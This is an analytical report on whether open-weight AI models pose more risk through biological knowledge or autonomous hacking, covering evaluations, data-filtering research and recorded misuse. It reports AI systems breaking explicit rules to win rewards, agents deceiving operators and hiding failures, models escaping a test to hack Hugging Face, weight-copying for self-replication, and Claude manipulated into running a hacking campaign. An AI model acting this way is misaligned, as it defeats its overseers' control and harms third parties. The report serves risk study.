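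AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and this warning matters most in biology. An agent can do some biological work entirely on a computer, such as designing DNA fragments or analysing data, but the rest needs a laboratory or a person. The robot demonstration in *ABC-Bench* used a closed model.

A biological equivalent of a cyber range would have an agent spend several weeks planning a harmless project, ordering materials, interpreting failed experiments and changing its plan. Nobody appears to have published such a test with a current open-weight model. These models score close to closed models in biology, but that does not show that they could manage such a project. GLM-5.2 was also close to closed models on hacking technique but could not finish Irregular's scenarios.

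### Self-replication and unauthorised actions

Evaluators usually test self-replication in parts, because a complete test would require letting a model spread. RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, covers four groups of skills: getting money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, installing the copy on new machines, and keeping it running. The closed models of early 2025 could rent cloud computers and copy weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to set up copies that would last.

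An agent built on an open-weight model can download its own weights, so the other skills needed for self-replication matter more. The hacking results provide indirect evidence about some of them. GLM-5.3 moved through simulated networks and coordinated work on several machines, which an agent would also need to do to install copies of itself on other people's computers. Nobody appears to have published a full self-replication test of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

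An agent would still have trouble finding hardware to run a large model. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 shares its base model. CAISI used a compressed format that takes about one byte per parameter, so the weights alone fill roughly 750 gigabytes of memory. Very few of the machines that an agent could break into have enough graphics processors to run a model of that size. However, Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3-Flash suggests that smaller models can already do some serious hacking.

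An agent can also do damage without copying itself, either because it ignores its instructions or because an outsider gives it new ones. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as US closed models.

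GLM-5.3 also broke rules without any attacker involved. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly prohibited it from writing out code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the correct answer. Irregular interpreted this as *reward hacking*, in which a model breaks a constraint to get a result that earns a reward. The violation did no harm in the test, but an agent with access to real systems could break restrictions in the same way. Training that rewards correct answers without checking how the model reached them could make this behavior worse.

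Closed models have a worse record of actual incidents than open-weight ones. By September 2026, Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents using Chinese models acted deceptively, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control on their own, as agents at US companies had. That may be because the US companies' models are more capable, or because an incident on a private machine is less likely to come to light.

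## Can either source be removed before release or restored afterwards?

A developer can keep much of the dangerous biological knowledge out of a model by removing documents about it from the training data. But people who have the weights can train the model on the missing subject, and researchers have restored filtered abilities in small models for less than $100 of computing. Nobody appears to have shown a way to limit a model's autonomy that would still work after its weights are released.

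Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's refusals cheaply, so the risk depends on what the model can do without them.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues published a study of how dangerous OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss could become after release. They tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, in a separate run, in cybersecurity. Both runs started from the same model and used OpenAI's best internal training methods, so they come fairly close to a controlled comparison of the two subjects.

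The team assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good post-training software, a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and the ability to collect specialist data. This adversary could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do substantial further training. In biology, the team compared the resulting model with three open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that did not refuse requests. In cybersecurity, the team compared it only with o3.

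| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Biology questions, laboratory protocols with planted mistakes, browsing tasks | 264 hacking exercises, with a command line and a browser |
| Refusals before training | Refused the most sensitive test | Never refused |
| Effect of training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gain on professional-level exercises, within the margin of error |
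| Compared with o3 | Lower on most of OpenAI's tests, about level on SecureBio's | No better on any test |
| Clearest remaining weakness | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Attacking simulated networks, where every model scored zero without hints |

Training raised gpt-oss's score on a test of long written answers about creating a biological threat from zero to above the expert baseline of about 20%. The model had scored zero only because it refused to answer, so much of the gain reflects knowledge that it already had or could find online. Training was less effective at improving its troubleshooting. The model practised on laboratory protocols with deliberately planted mistakes, but it still found fewer mistakes than experts did.

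The trained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and trailed it on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Still, the release probably added little to what attackers could already download. Without a browser or extra training, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. The other models did not get the same extra training, so the study probably underestimates what attackers could already get from them.

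In cybersecurity, further training barely helped. The team also had gpt-oss imitate successful runs by a stronger model and let it choose the best of several possible next actions, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points. No model, including o3, succeeded on any of the five simulated networks without hints from the evaluators, although four were supposed to be easy. Most failures came from general weaknesses at long tasks.

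These results suggest that in August 2025 an attacker could access an open-weight model's biological knowledge fairly easily, but that even a well-funded attacker would have struggled to turn the same model into an autonomous hacker. The study may have missed some of the model's hacking potential. The hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and Wallace and colleagues note that more elaborate software that splits a task among several agents has improved results in other studies.

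### Why later models may respond differently

Specialist training failed because gpt-oss was weak at long tasks in general. Suppose an agent gets through a task without a general mistake 10% of the time, and has the necessary hacking technique 50% of the time. If the two are independent, it succeeds in 5% of attempts. Training that gives it the technique 75% of the time raises its success rate only to 7.5%. For an agent that avoids general mistakes 80% of the time, the same training raises the success rate from 40% to 60%.

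These numbers are invented, but open-weight models have since moved in that direction. Kimi K3 finished a whole simulated attack once in ten runs, whereas gpt-oss could not complete even the easy networks in OpenAI's tests. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks with the post-training that produced GLM-5.3. A released base model can therefore have much more room for improvement than gpt-oss seemed to have, though an outsider might not be able to achieve the same gain, because this was a developer's full training effort and presumably went well beyond 264 exercises.

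The same experiment on Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 would be much more informative than the 2025 result, but nobody appears to have published one. Until someone does, it would be unwise to assume that further training adds little to an open-weight model's hacking ability.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Data filtering happens much earlier, before the model has learned anything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on versions without documents related to biological threats.

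The filter started with a list of suspicious terms that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. A milder version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase to about 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

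The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing gives 25%. O'Brien and colleagues distrusted that test because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they also measured the probability the models assigned to each answer when the other options weren't shown. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had no clear effect on general knowledge, reading comprehension or common-sense reasoning.

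The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of related scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. They also did not regain the knowledge when the team trained them on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly broke the other safeguards. This matters because people often adapt open-weight models for harmless purposes. Safeguards added after training are usually much weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a few dozen training examples can undo them within minutes.

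Resistance to 10,000 training steps is less impressive given how little such a run costs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor, or roughly $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and collecting truly hazardous material would require rarer expertise.

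However, an attacker might not need data of that quality. O'Brien and colleagues say that how data quality affects the attack's success is poorly understood. The difficulty of restoring the model also stops being a barrier once someone shares a restored copy, because other people can download it without any data or expertise of their own.

### When the information is in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that were hard for non-experts to answer alone but easy with the right paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. An agent with a browser could fetch such an abstract itself.

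*Circuit breaking*, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a dangerous subject, prevented the models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering also improved protection against several other attacks. But every defence failed when the team both trained the model further and gave it the abstract. The team also taught models false information about biological threats, but this often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

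O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document with a search tool could read it without the model, so the model would add little. This argument is fair for a fact stated plainly in one abstract, but weaker for a novice who does not know what to search for or cannot understand the paper. The uplift trials suggest that finding and explaining sources is a large part of how models help.

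The open-book test also used questions whose answers appeared in the text provided. Working out why an experiment failed may require familiarity with hundreds of papers, which a model may not get from a few search results. Filtering may therefore do more to prevent a model from troubleshooting experiments than from answering simple questions, but the test did not measure this.

Autonomy makes filtering less effective, and a filter that works well on a chatbot may do much less on an agent with the same gaps in its knowledge. A stronger agent can search for longer, judge which sources are relevant and combine them. It could also help an attacker write the code needed to train a filtered model.

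### Why halving the data had no visible effect

OpenAI also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's training data, with a less encouraging result. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused the filters for hazardous content from its earlier model GPT-4o and roughly halved several biology datasets. To test the effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. When neither model refused to answer, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

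The difference from *Deep Ignorance* could come from how much material on the subject was removed. Halving a dataset still leaves many documents on most subjects. If 20 documents explain a technique and a model needs only five to learn it, the model can still learn it after ten are removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the subject, and accepted that they would lose many harmless documents too.

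The comparison also doesn't show whether OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous content worked, and two models from the same company can differ in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, which is mildly reassuring. But they add that restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI removed could still improve the model further.

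*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from studies like these that filtering can work but may depend on how the developer does it. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the documents that accompany new models often leave out how much data the developer removed. A statement that a developer "filtered the training data" could describe either approach.

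### Filtering larger models

*Deep Ignorance* tested one model size, and the strongest open-weight models are at least about a hundred times larger. Larger models might need stricter filters because they can learn from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the opposite trend in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

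Rathi and Radford tested removing whole documents and removing individual tokens, which can delete a medical passage from an otherwise harmless page. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. They measure how much filtering slows the original learning, so restoring the knowledge afterwards does not necessarily take 7,000 times as much compute.

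The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses, or from search results in the prompt. Maiwald and colleagues report that another team has since found the same growing effect in language models with up to 5 billion parameters, but those models are far smaller than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

Maiwald and colleagues tested protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others, and the gap grew with model size. Restoring the lost performance in the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one processor and cost $47 to $79. The restored model became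 slightly worse at predicting other proteins.

The cost of restoration rose with model size, which could help protect much larger models. It rose roughly in proportion to size from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, and faster between the two sizes below that. If the cost kept rising in proportion, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. If it rose with the square of the size, it would cost $470,000 to $790,000. Protein models may be a poor guide to chatbots, and this extrapolation goes far beyond the data. But even the higher estimate falls within the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed for its adversary, and almost any organised group could afford the lower one.

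### Suppressing knowledge during training

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the effects of filtering last longer, also using medicine as the stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

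| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering and suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to lose knowledge it already has, which in this experiment was any medical knowledge it had picked up despite the filter. It added little. Suppression during training did much better, and its advantage over document filtering grew from about threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is still less text than 20 novels, and only about 0.01% of the text used in the model's original training. Suppression also damaged the largest model's knowledge of ordinary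 biology slightly more than document filtering alone did.

*Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models resisted hundreds of millions of tokens of further training. Glarou and Jaggi's figures seem to contradict this, perhaps because they measured how much training a model needed to predict medical articles well, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions. A model could pick up a field's style and vocabulary long before it learns the facts. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a general problem with comparing studies of how long safeguards last, since they use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success.

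Findings also differ on how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. This may be partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. That can't be the whole explanation, because the amount of text needed to undo document filtering barely changed with model size in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, but the amount of data needed clearly grew for the protein models.

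Another approach keeps the data but tries to confine what the model learns from it to parameters that can be removed. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), researchers trained small models to store knowledge of a chosen subject in a particular set of parameters, which a developer could delete before release. The developer could keep the complete version for trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers. But the largest model had only 254 million parameters, and the researchers expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable when someone puts the information in the prompt.

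These methods can be useful without lasting forever. If restoring a model costs more than training an equivalent one from scratch, an attacker has no reason to restore it. But the cost of training from scratch falls as hardware and methods improve, so a safeguard mostly gives time to put other defences in place. For biology, those could include better screening of DNA orders and controls on access to the most sensitive data. Maiwald and colleagues consider data controls promising because their models did not learn to predict the virus families missing from their training data well from other proteins. However, much of the relevant protein data is already public.

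### Why hacking skill is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific knowledge because that knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of training documents. A model is unlikely to work out the details of a specialised virology procedure from recipes or computer code. A developer can remove most of the relevant papers without making the model worse at programming, translating or summarising.

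Hacking relies much more on ordinary skills. An agent that attacks a network has to read code, write scripts, interpret error messages and use a command line, as a coding assistant does. A developer could remove descriptions of specific attacks, but a good programmer can work out many attacks from the code itself. GLM-5.3 used its memory of popular open-source programs to find flaws in them. Filtering that code out of the training data would make the model less useful to programmers.

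Defenders also use descriptions of attacks to recognise them and to test whether a repair works. Casper and colleagues therefore list filtering as an open problem where harmful abilities are closely tied to beneficial ones, and give offensive and defensive cybersecurity as their example. Rathi and Radford identify a related weakness in their own method. Their classifier removes text about a subject as a substitute for removing the text that gives a model the ability, and for hacking the two could differ a great deal.

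Biology has some of the same problem. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so trying to remove one from a finished model tends to damage the other. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* would probably make a model less useful to a virologist. Very narrow filtering doesn't solve this, because according to Casper and colleagues, removing a niche scientific topic seems to protect less durably than removing a whole field. The loss matters less in biology, though, because most users can do without virology, while many users of open-weight models want them to write code.

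Researchers have tried to remove hacking knowledge after training. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a method that greatly lowered a model's scores on offensive cybersecurity questions and had little effect on its general computing knowledge. But the test consisted of questions and answers, which can be a poor guide to whether a model can carry out an attack, as GLM-5.2 showed. While working on a real system, a model might discover a technique it could not name in a test, or fail to use one it could.

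It is also unclear how long such removal would last. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that none reliably makes a model forget when the attacker has the weights. The methods mostly suppress the model's output and leave much of the underlying knowledge in place.

### Can a developer limit autonomy?

Autonomy is even more general than hacking skill. Planning, noticing mistakes, keeping track of a long task and using tools all help with legitimate work, and no small set of documents contains these skills, so a filter has no obvious target. None of the filtering studies above tested whether a model could still carry out long tasks, which would have been hard to measure in models of the sizes they used.

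A developer could instead withhold some of the training that produces autonomy. Models improve at long tasks largely through post-training, so a company could release a model before that phase and keep the finished agent on its own servers. This would deprive ordinary users of the agent as well, and it would only delay other groups with enough money and skill. Experience with gpt-oss suggests the delay could be significant for an attacker with a few hundred training exercises. Judging by GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would probably be much shorter for another AI company.

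A developer can leave knowledge out of a model relatively easily, but an outsider with the right documents can restore it cheaply, at least in small models. Autonomy is hard to leave out of a useful model. If a model lacks it, an outsider may need expensive training to add it. An attacker can also wait for the next open-weight release, which has recently been a faster way to get a better agent than training one.

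Moonshot says it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills before release. This seems to be the closest a major open-weight developer has come to limiting what an agent can do. The model still scored far above Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. The results don't show how much higher it would have scored without the reduction, or how easily further training could reverse the reduction. Reducing hacking skills would also leave the model's general ability to carry out long tasks intact.

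Limits outside the model are easier to build and to remove. A developer can release an agent with software that requires approval before risky actions or stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. This could prevent accidents among people who leave the software on, but a malicious user can run the weights without it.

To reduce the risk of losing control of an agent, a developer might try to change what it tends to do with its autonomy, but filtering the training data seems poorly suited to this too. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were not consistently better than other models at resisting later harmful training. They suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Rathi and Radford are more hopeful and suggest removing material that could help a model deceive its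 overseers, such as descriptions of how researchers monitor and test AI systems. They have not tested the idea, and an agent with a browser could also look that material up.

The UK AI Security Institute lists two techniques among the most important for managing the risks of open-weight models, based on its researchers' best guesses. One is careful selection of training data, which mainly addresses knowledge. The other is an audit in which evaluators get full access to a model before release and train it to be as dangerous as they can. The audit can also cover autonomy, but it only measures the danger. If the danger is unacceptable and the developer has no lasting way to reduce it, the only option left is to keep the weights closed.

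## What do recorded cases of misuse show?

Most recorded misuse of AI involves closed models. In the hacking cases, these models increasingly carry out parts of the attack, while in the biology cases they have mostly advised working scientists and drafted documents for them. Security researchers have also found a few attacks that used open-weight models, but they probably miss many others, because someone who runs a downloaded model privately leaves no record with its developer.

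### Closed models that carried out attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a suspected state-sponsored group manipulated Claude into acting as a hacking agent. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own. People started the campaign and made the critical decisions.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares this group with 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The group used 30 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and dozens of medium-risk actors each used about as many. The group was unusual because its members had connected Claude to existing hacking tools and let it link the stages of an attack. The number of techniques is a rough measure of how much hacking knowledge an attacker draws on,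 so this comparison suggests that the extra danger came mainly from autonomy.

Few of the 832 accounts used Claude this way. About 67% used it to develop malware, while 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network. Writing malware falls between advice and action, because the model does skilled work but a person still has to use the result. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

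Anthropic's newer cases involve more autonomy. In its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, AI executed or orchestrated most of the hacking operations. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media outlets, and got inside at least 14 of them. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

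Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the cases do not show how most attackers use AI. People also kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, such as which targets to attack and how to make money from the results. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Autonomy therefore seems to have increased the number and speed of attacks more than the damage to each victim.

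The attacks didn't require rare knowledge either. Anthropic found that none of them depended on an entirely new technique. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a similar case from early 2026, in which an unsophisticated Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. The criminal got in through exposed management ports and weak passwords, and AWS didn't see them exploit any flaws in the devices' software. A competent hacker could have attacked one such device without AI, but attacking hundreds in less than six weeks would have taken a lot of work.

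### Models that gave advice

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) finds that hackers, like ordinary users, still mostly ask language models for help with research and troubleshooting. Google also found some agentic attacks, including one in which a group with suspected links to China used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology company.

In one case reported by Google, criminals were planning a mass attack with a *zero-day exploit*, which takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped them find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code had a textbook style and included an invented severity score. Google does not believe they used its own model, Gemini, but it has not identified the model they did use, so the case can't count as evidence about either open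 or closed models.

The biology cases come from Anthropic, which disclosed five in September 2026. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Claude helped plan the study, analyse data and edit the write-up. Anthropic judged this help limited and mostly clerical, because its filters had restricted the researcher to its weakest models. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The filters allowed it because the project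 aimed to weaken a virus. A third case also began with a grant application, for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, but Anthropic's filter blocked the request.

The remaining two researchers used Claude in computational work on toxins. A model can do much of this kind of work itself, rather than only advise on it.

These cases provide little evidence about whether a model can turn a novice into a threat, because all of the scientists had training and at least some appeared to have laboratories and biological materials. Anthropic reads the cases as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states evade its access controls, not that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent. When it reviewed 30 days of activity connected to institutions of such states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

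### Attacks that used open-weight models

The most detailed account of an attack with an open-weight model comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking hacker ran a DeepSeek model as an agent and sent it instructions through Telegram. The agent looked for targets and their weaknesses, found attack tools and launched attacks without human intervention. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the targets were organisations in Asia. However, Unit 42 attributes the confirmed impact to the hacker's manual exploitation.

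This case fits the test results, in which DeepSeek's models did better on short hacking tasks than on long attacks. But a single case is weak evidence, and the hacker may have preferred to do the final stage by hand.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, has found several more cases. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that, according to TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI. AI may not explain the whole increase, because the groups may also have grown for other reasons. The table includes three of TeamT5's cases and one from Anthropic.

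| User | What the model did | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker tracked by Unit 42 | Found targets and launched attacks as an agent | Strong: Unit 42 names DeepSeek and the agent software |
| Grimfengxi, a hacking group | Created code to exploit software flaws | Fairly strong: TeamT5 names DeepSeek and has obtained scripts and logs from hackers linked to the Chinese government |
| Teleboyi, a hacking group | Collected 1,000 internet addresses and mapped a company's domains | Fairly strong, for the same reasons |
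| Huapi, a hacking group | Helped attack a Taiwanese company's email system | Moderate: TeamT5 identifies a Chinese model that was "likely" DeepSeek |
| China-based defence researcher | Connected to software for choosing radar and air-defence targets | Weak: Anthropic reports a self-hosted model but does not name it |

Even strong evidence that an attacker used a DeepSeek model does not show that the attacker downloaded the weights. DeepSeek also offers its models through its own servers, and the attacker could have used that service even if the company had never published the weights. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude. If so, Claude may have answered a request that was logged as going to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so this accusation needs independent confirmation.

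TeamT5's researchers say that Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly capable and has weak safeguards. They had not recorded any incident involving the stronger Kimi K3, which they believe is too expensive for hackers to run. For these attackers, cost seems to matter more than having the best model available. Some also use closed models. TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 had used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

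### Why investigators see more misuse of closed models

"So far, most documented activity has used closed-weight models," according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary on criminal use of AI from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. This could mean that criminals prefer closed models, or that investigators are better at catching people who use them.

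The developer of a closed model can search its own logs for misuse, which is how Anthropic found the 832 accounts and the five biology cases. Those accounts all belonged to Claude users, so the data cannot show how many attackers used something else. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that this kind of oversight is much harder when people run a model on their own hardware. Investigators then have to rely on traces attackers leave, such as the scripts and logs that TeamT5 obtained. Anthropic could see that the defence researcher had a self-hosted model because the same person also used Claude.

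If *C* and *O* are the true numbers of cases involving closed and open-weight models, and *d* is the share of each that investigators document, then:

closed models' share of recorded cases = C × d_C / (C × d_C + O × d_O)

Suppose people misuse closed and open-weight models 1,000 times each, and investigators document 20% of the misuse of closed models and 1% of the misuse of open-weight models. They would record 200 cases involving closed models and 10 involving open-weight ones, so closed models would account for about 95% of recorded cases but only half of the misuse. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real detection rates.

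The bias probably also affects the comparison between knowledge and autonomy. An agent that attacks a network leaves traces on the victim's machines, which investigators may find even if the attacker ran the model privately. But when someone asks a downloaded model about biology, outsiders have nothing to find until that person acts on the answers. Harmful advice from open-weight models is therefore the kind of misuse most likely to go unrecorded.

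CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models modified to remove their refusals. That figure does not measure how many people use them to cause harm.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-known AI attack of 2026 resulted from a loss of control over closed agents, not from a malicious user. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had broken out of a test of their hacking abilities, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face's servers, The Indian Express reports. The incident shows that the most capable agents can attack a real company without anyone telling them to, but it provides no direct evidence about open-weight models.

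Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the safeguards on US models hindered the company's defence. According to CBS News, Claude Opus and Fable had blocked its attempts at analysis because their safeguards treated the work as an attempted exploit. This is a documented benefit of open weights, but one incident isn't enough to show whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

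### What the cases can say about marginal risk

None of the reports on open-weight attacks shows that the attacker needed the release. An article in Lawfare describes an attack in which a low-skilled hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It argues that the hacker could now get the same level of automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on a private machine. That is plausible for simple attacks, but it is a judgement, not a test result. The hacker had already managed the attack with closed models, so in a case like this the release would mainly remove the developer's chance to notice and intervene.

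Anthropic's cases give mixed evidence on how well the developers of closed models can control misuse. The activist who targeted 42 organisations ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys (the credentials that give customers access to a model). The operator behind the chikungunya request regained access within days of a ban. But filters kept the avian influenza researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models and blocked many requests from a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons.

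People whose requests Claude refuses can also turn to other models. The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developer built a system that automatically sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic does not say whether those models had open weights, but an open-weight model would be a more dependable fallback because nobody could cut off access to it.

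Attackers steal API keys, open accounts under false identities and pay illicit resellers to reach closed models, which suggests that free open-weight models have not been full substitutes. Better performance is probably one reason, but Anthropic notes that a stolen key also provides free computing power and makes the attacker's activity look like the owner's. Attackers might therefore keep stealing keys even if open-weight models were just as capable.

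The recorded cases also lag behind the newest models. Unit 42's case became public in July 2026, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and Anthropic's cases end in August. Most of the activity took place before any open-weight model could complete the multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests, so the small number of confirmed open-weight cases is not good evidence that newer releases add little risk.

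## Which source do experts and developers think matters more, and why?

Experts and developers disagree, and few of them compare knowledge with autonomy directly. They mostly argue about biological weapons and hacking. These roughly correspond to knowledge and autonomy, because a person planning a biological attack mainly needs a model's knowledge, while a hacker can leave much of the work to an autonomous agent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries more about biological weapons than about hacking. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has concentrated on hacking. Others think the risk from open weights is small, or large but worth accepting.

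Experts and developers disagree less about whether an attack could happen. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern.

### Biology is harder to defend against

Amodei's greatest fear about AI is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the US. He considers open weights irrelevant to that danger. His second fear is that people will misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he argued that open-weight models may make such misuse more likely than closed models do, because developers lose control of a model once they release the weights.

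Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, explains that a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He ranks hacking below biological attacks because it is much less likely to kill people and because defenders have at least some hope of keeping up.

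The argument also depends on who would attack. People who can make a dangerous pathogen usually have years of training, a career and a lot to lose, so they rarely want to kill at random. The few people who do want to usually don't know how to make one. A model that coached them through making one would give them the ability without the discipline that normally comes with it.

Some biosecurity experts doubt that a lack of ability is the main thing preventing biological attacks. Transformer points out that the US alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Most of the experts it interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. One counted fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in all of history,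 too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people.

Amodei calls a version of this the best objection to his view. Making a bioweapon takes months of patience and might infect the attacker, so perhaps few people would try even if they could. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as many people are able to carry one out, but he considers reluctance a weak protection because a single person with a motive would be enough. The PhD figure is good evidence that trained people seldom want to attack, but it is weaker evidence against Amodei, because he argues that untrained people with a grievance may have different motives.

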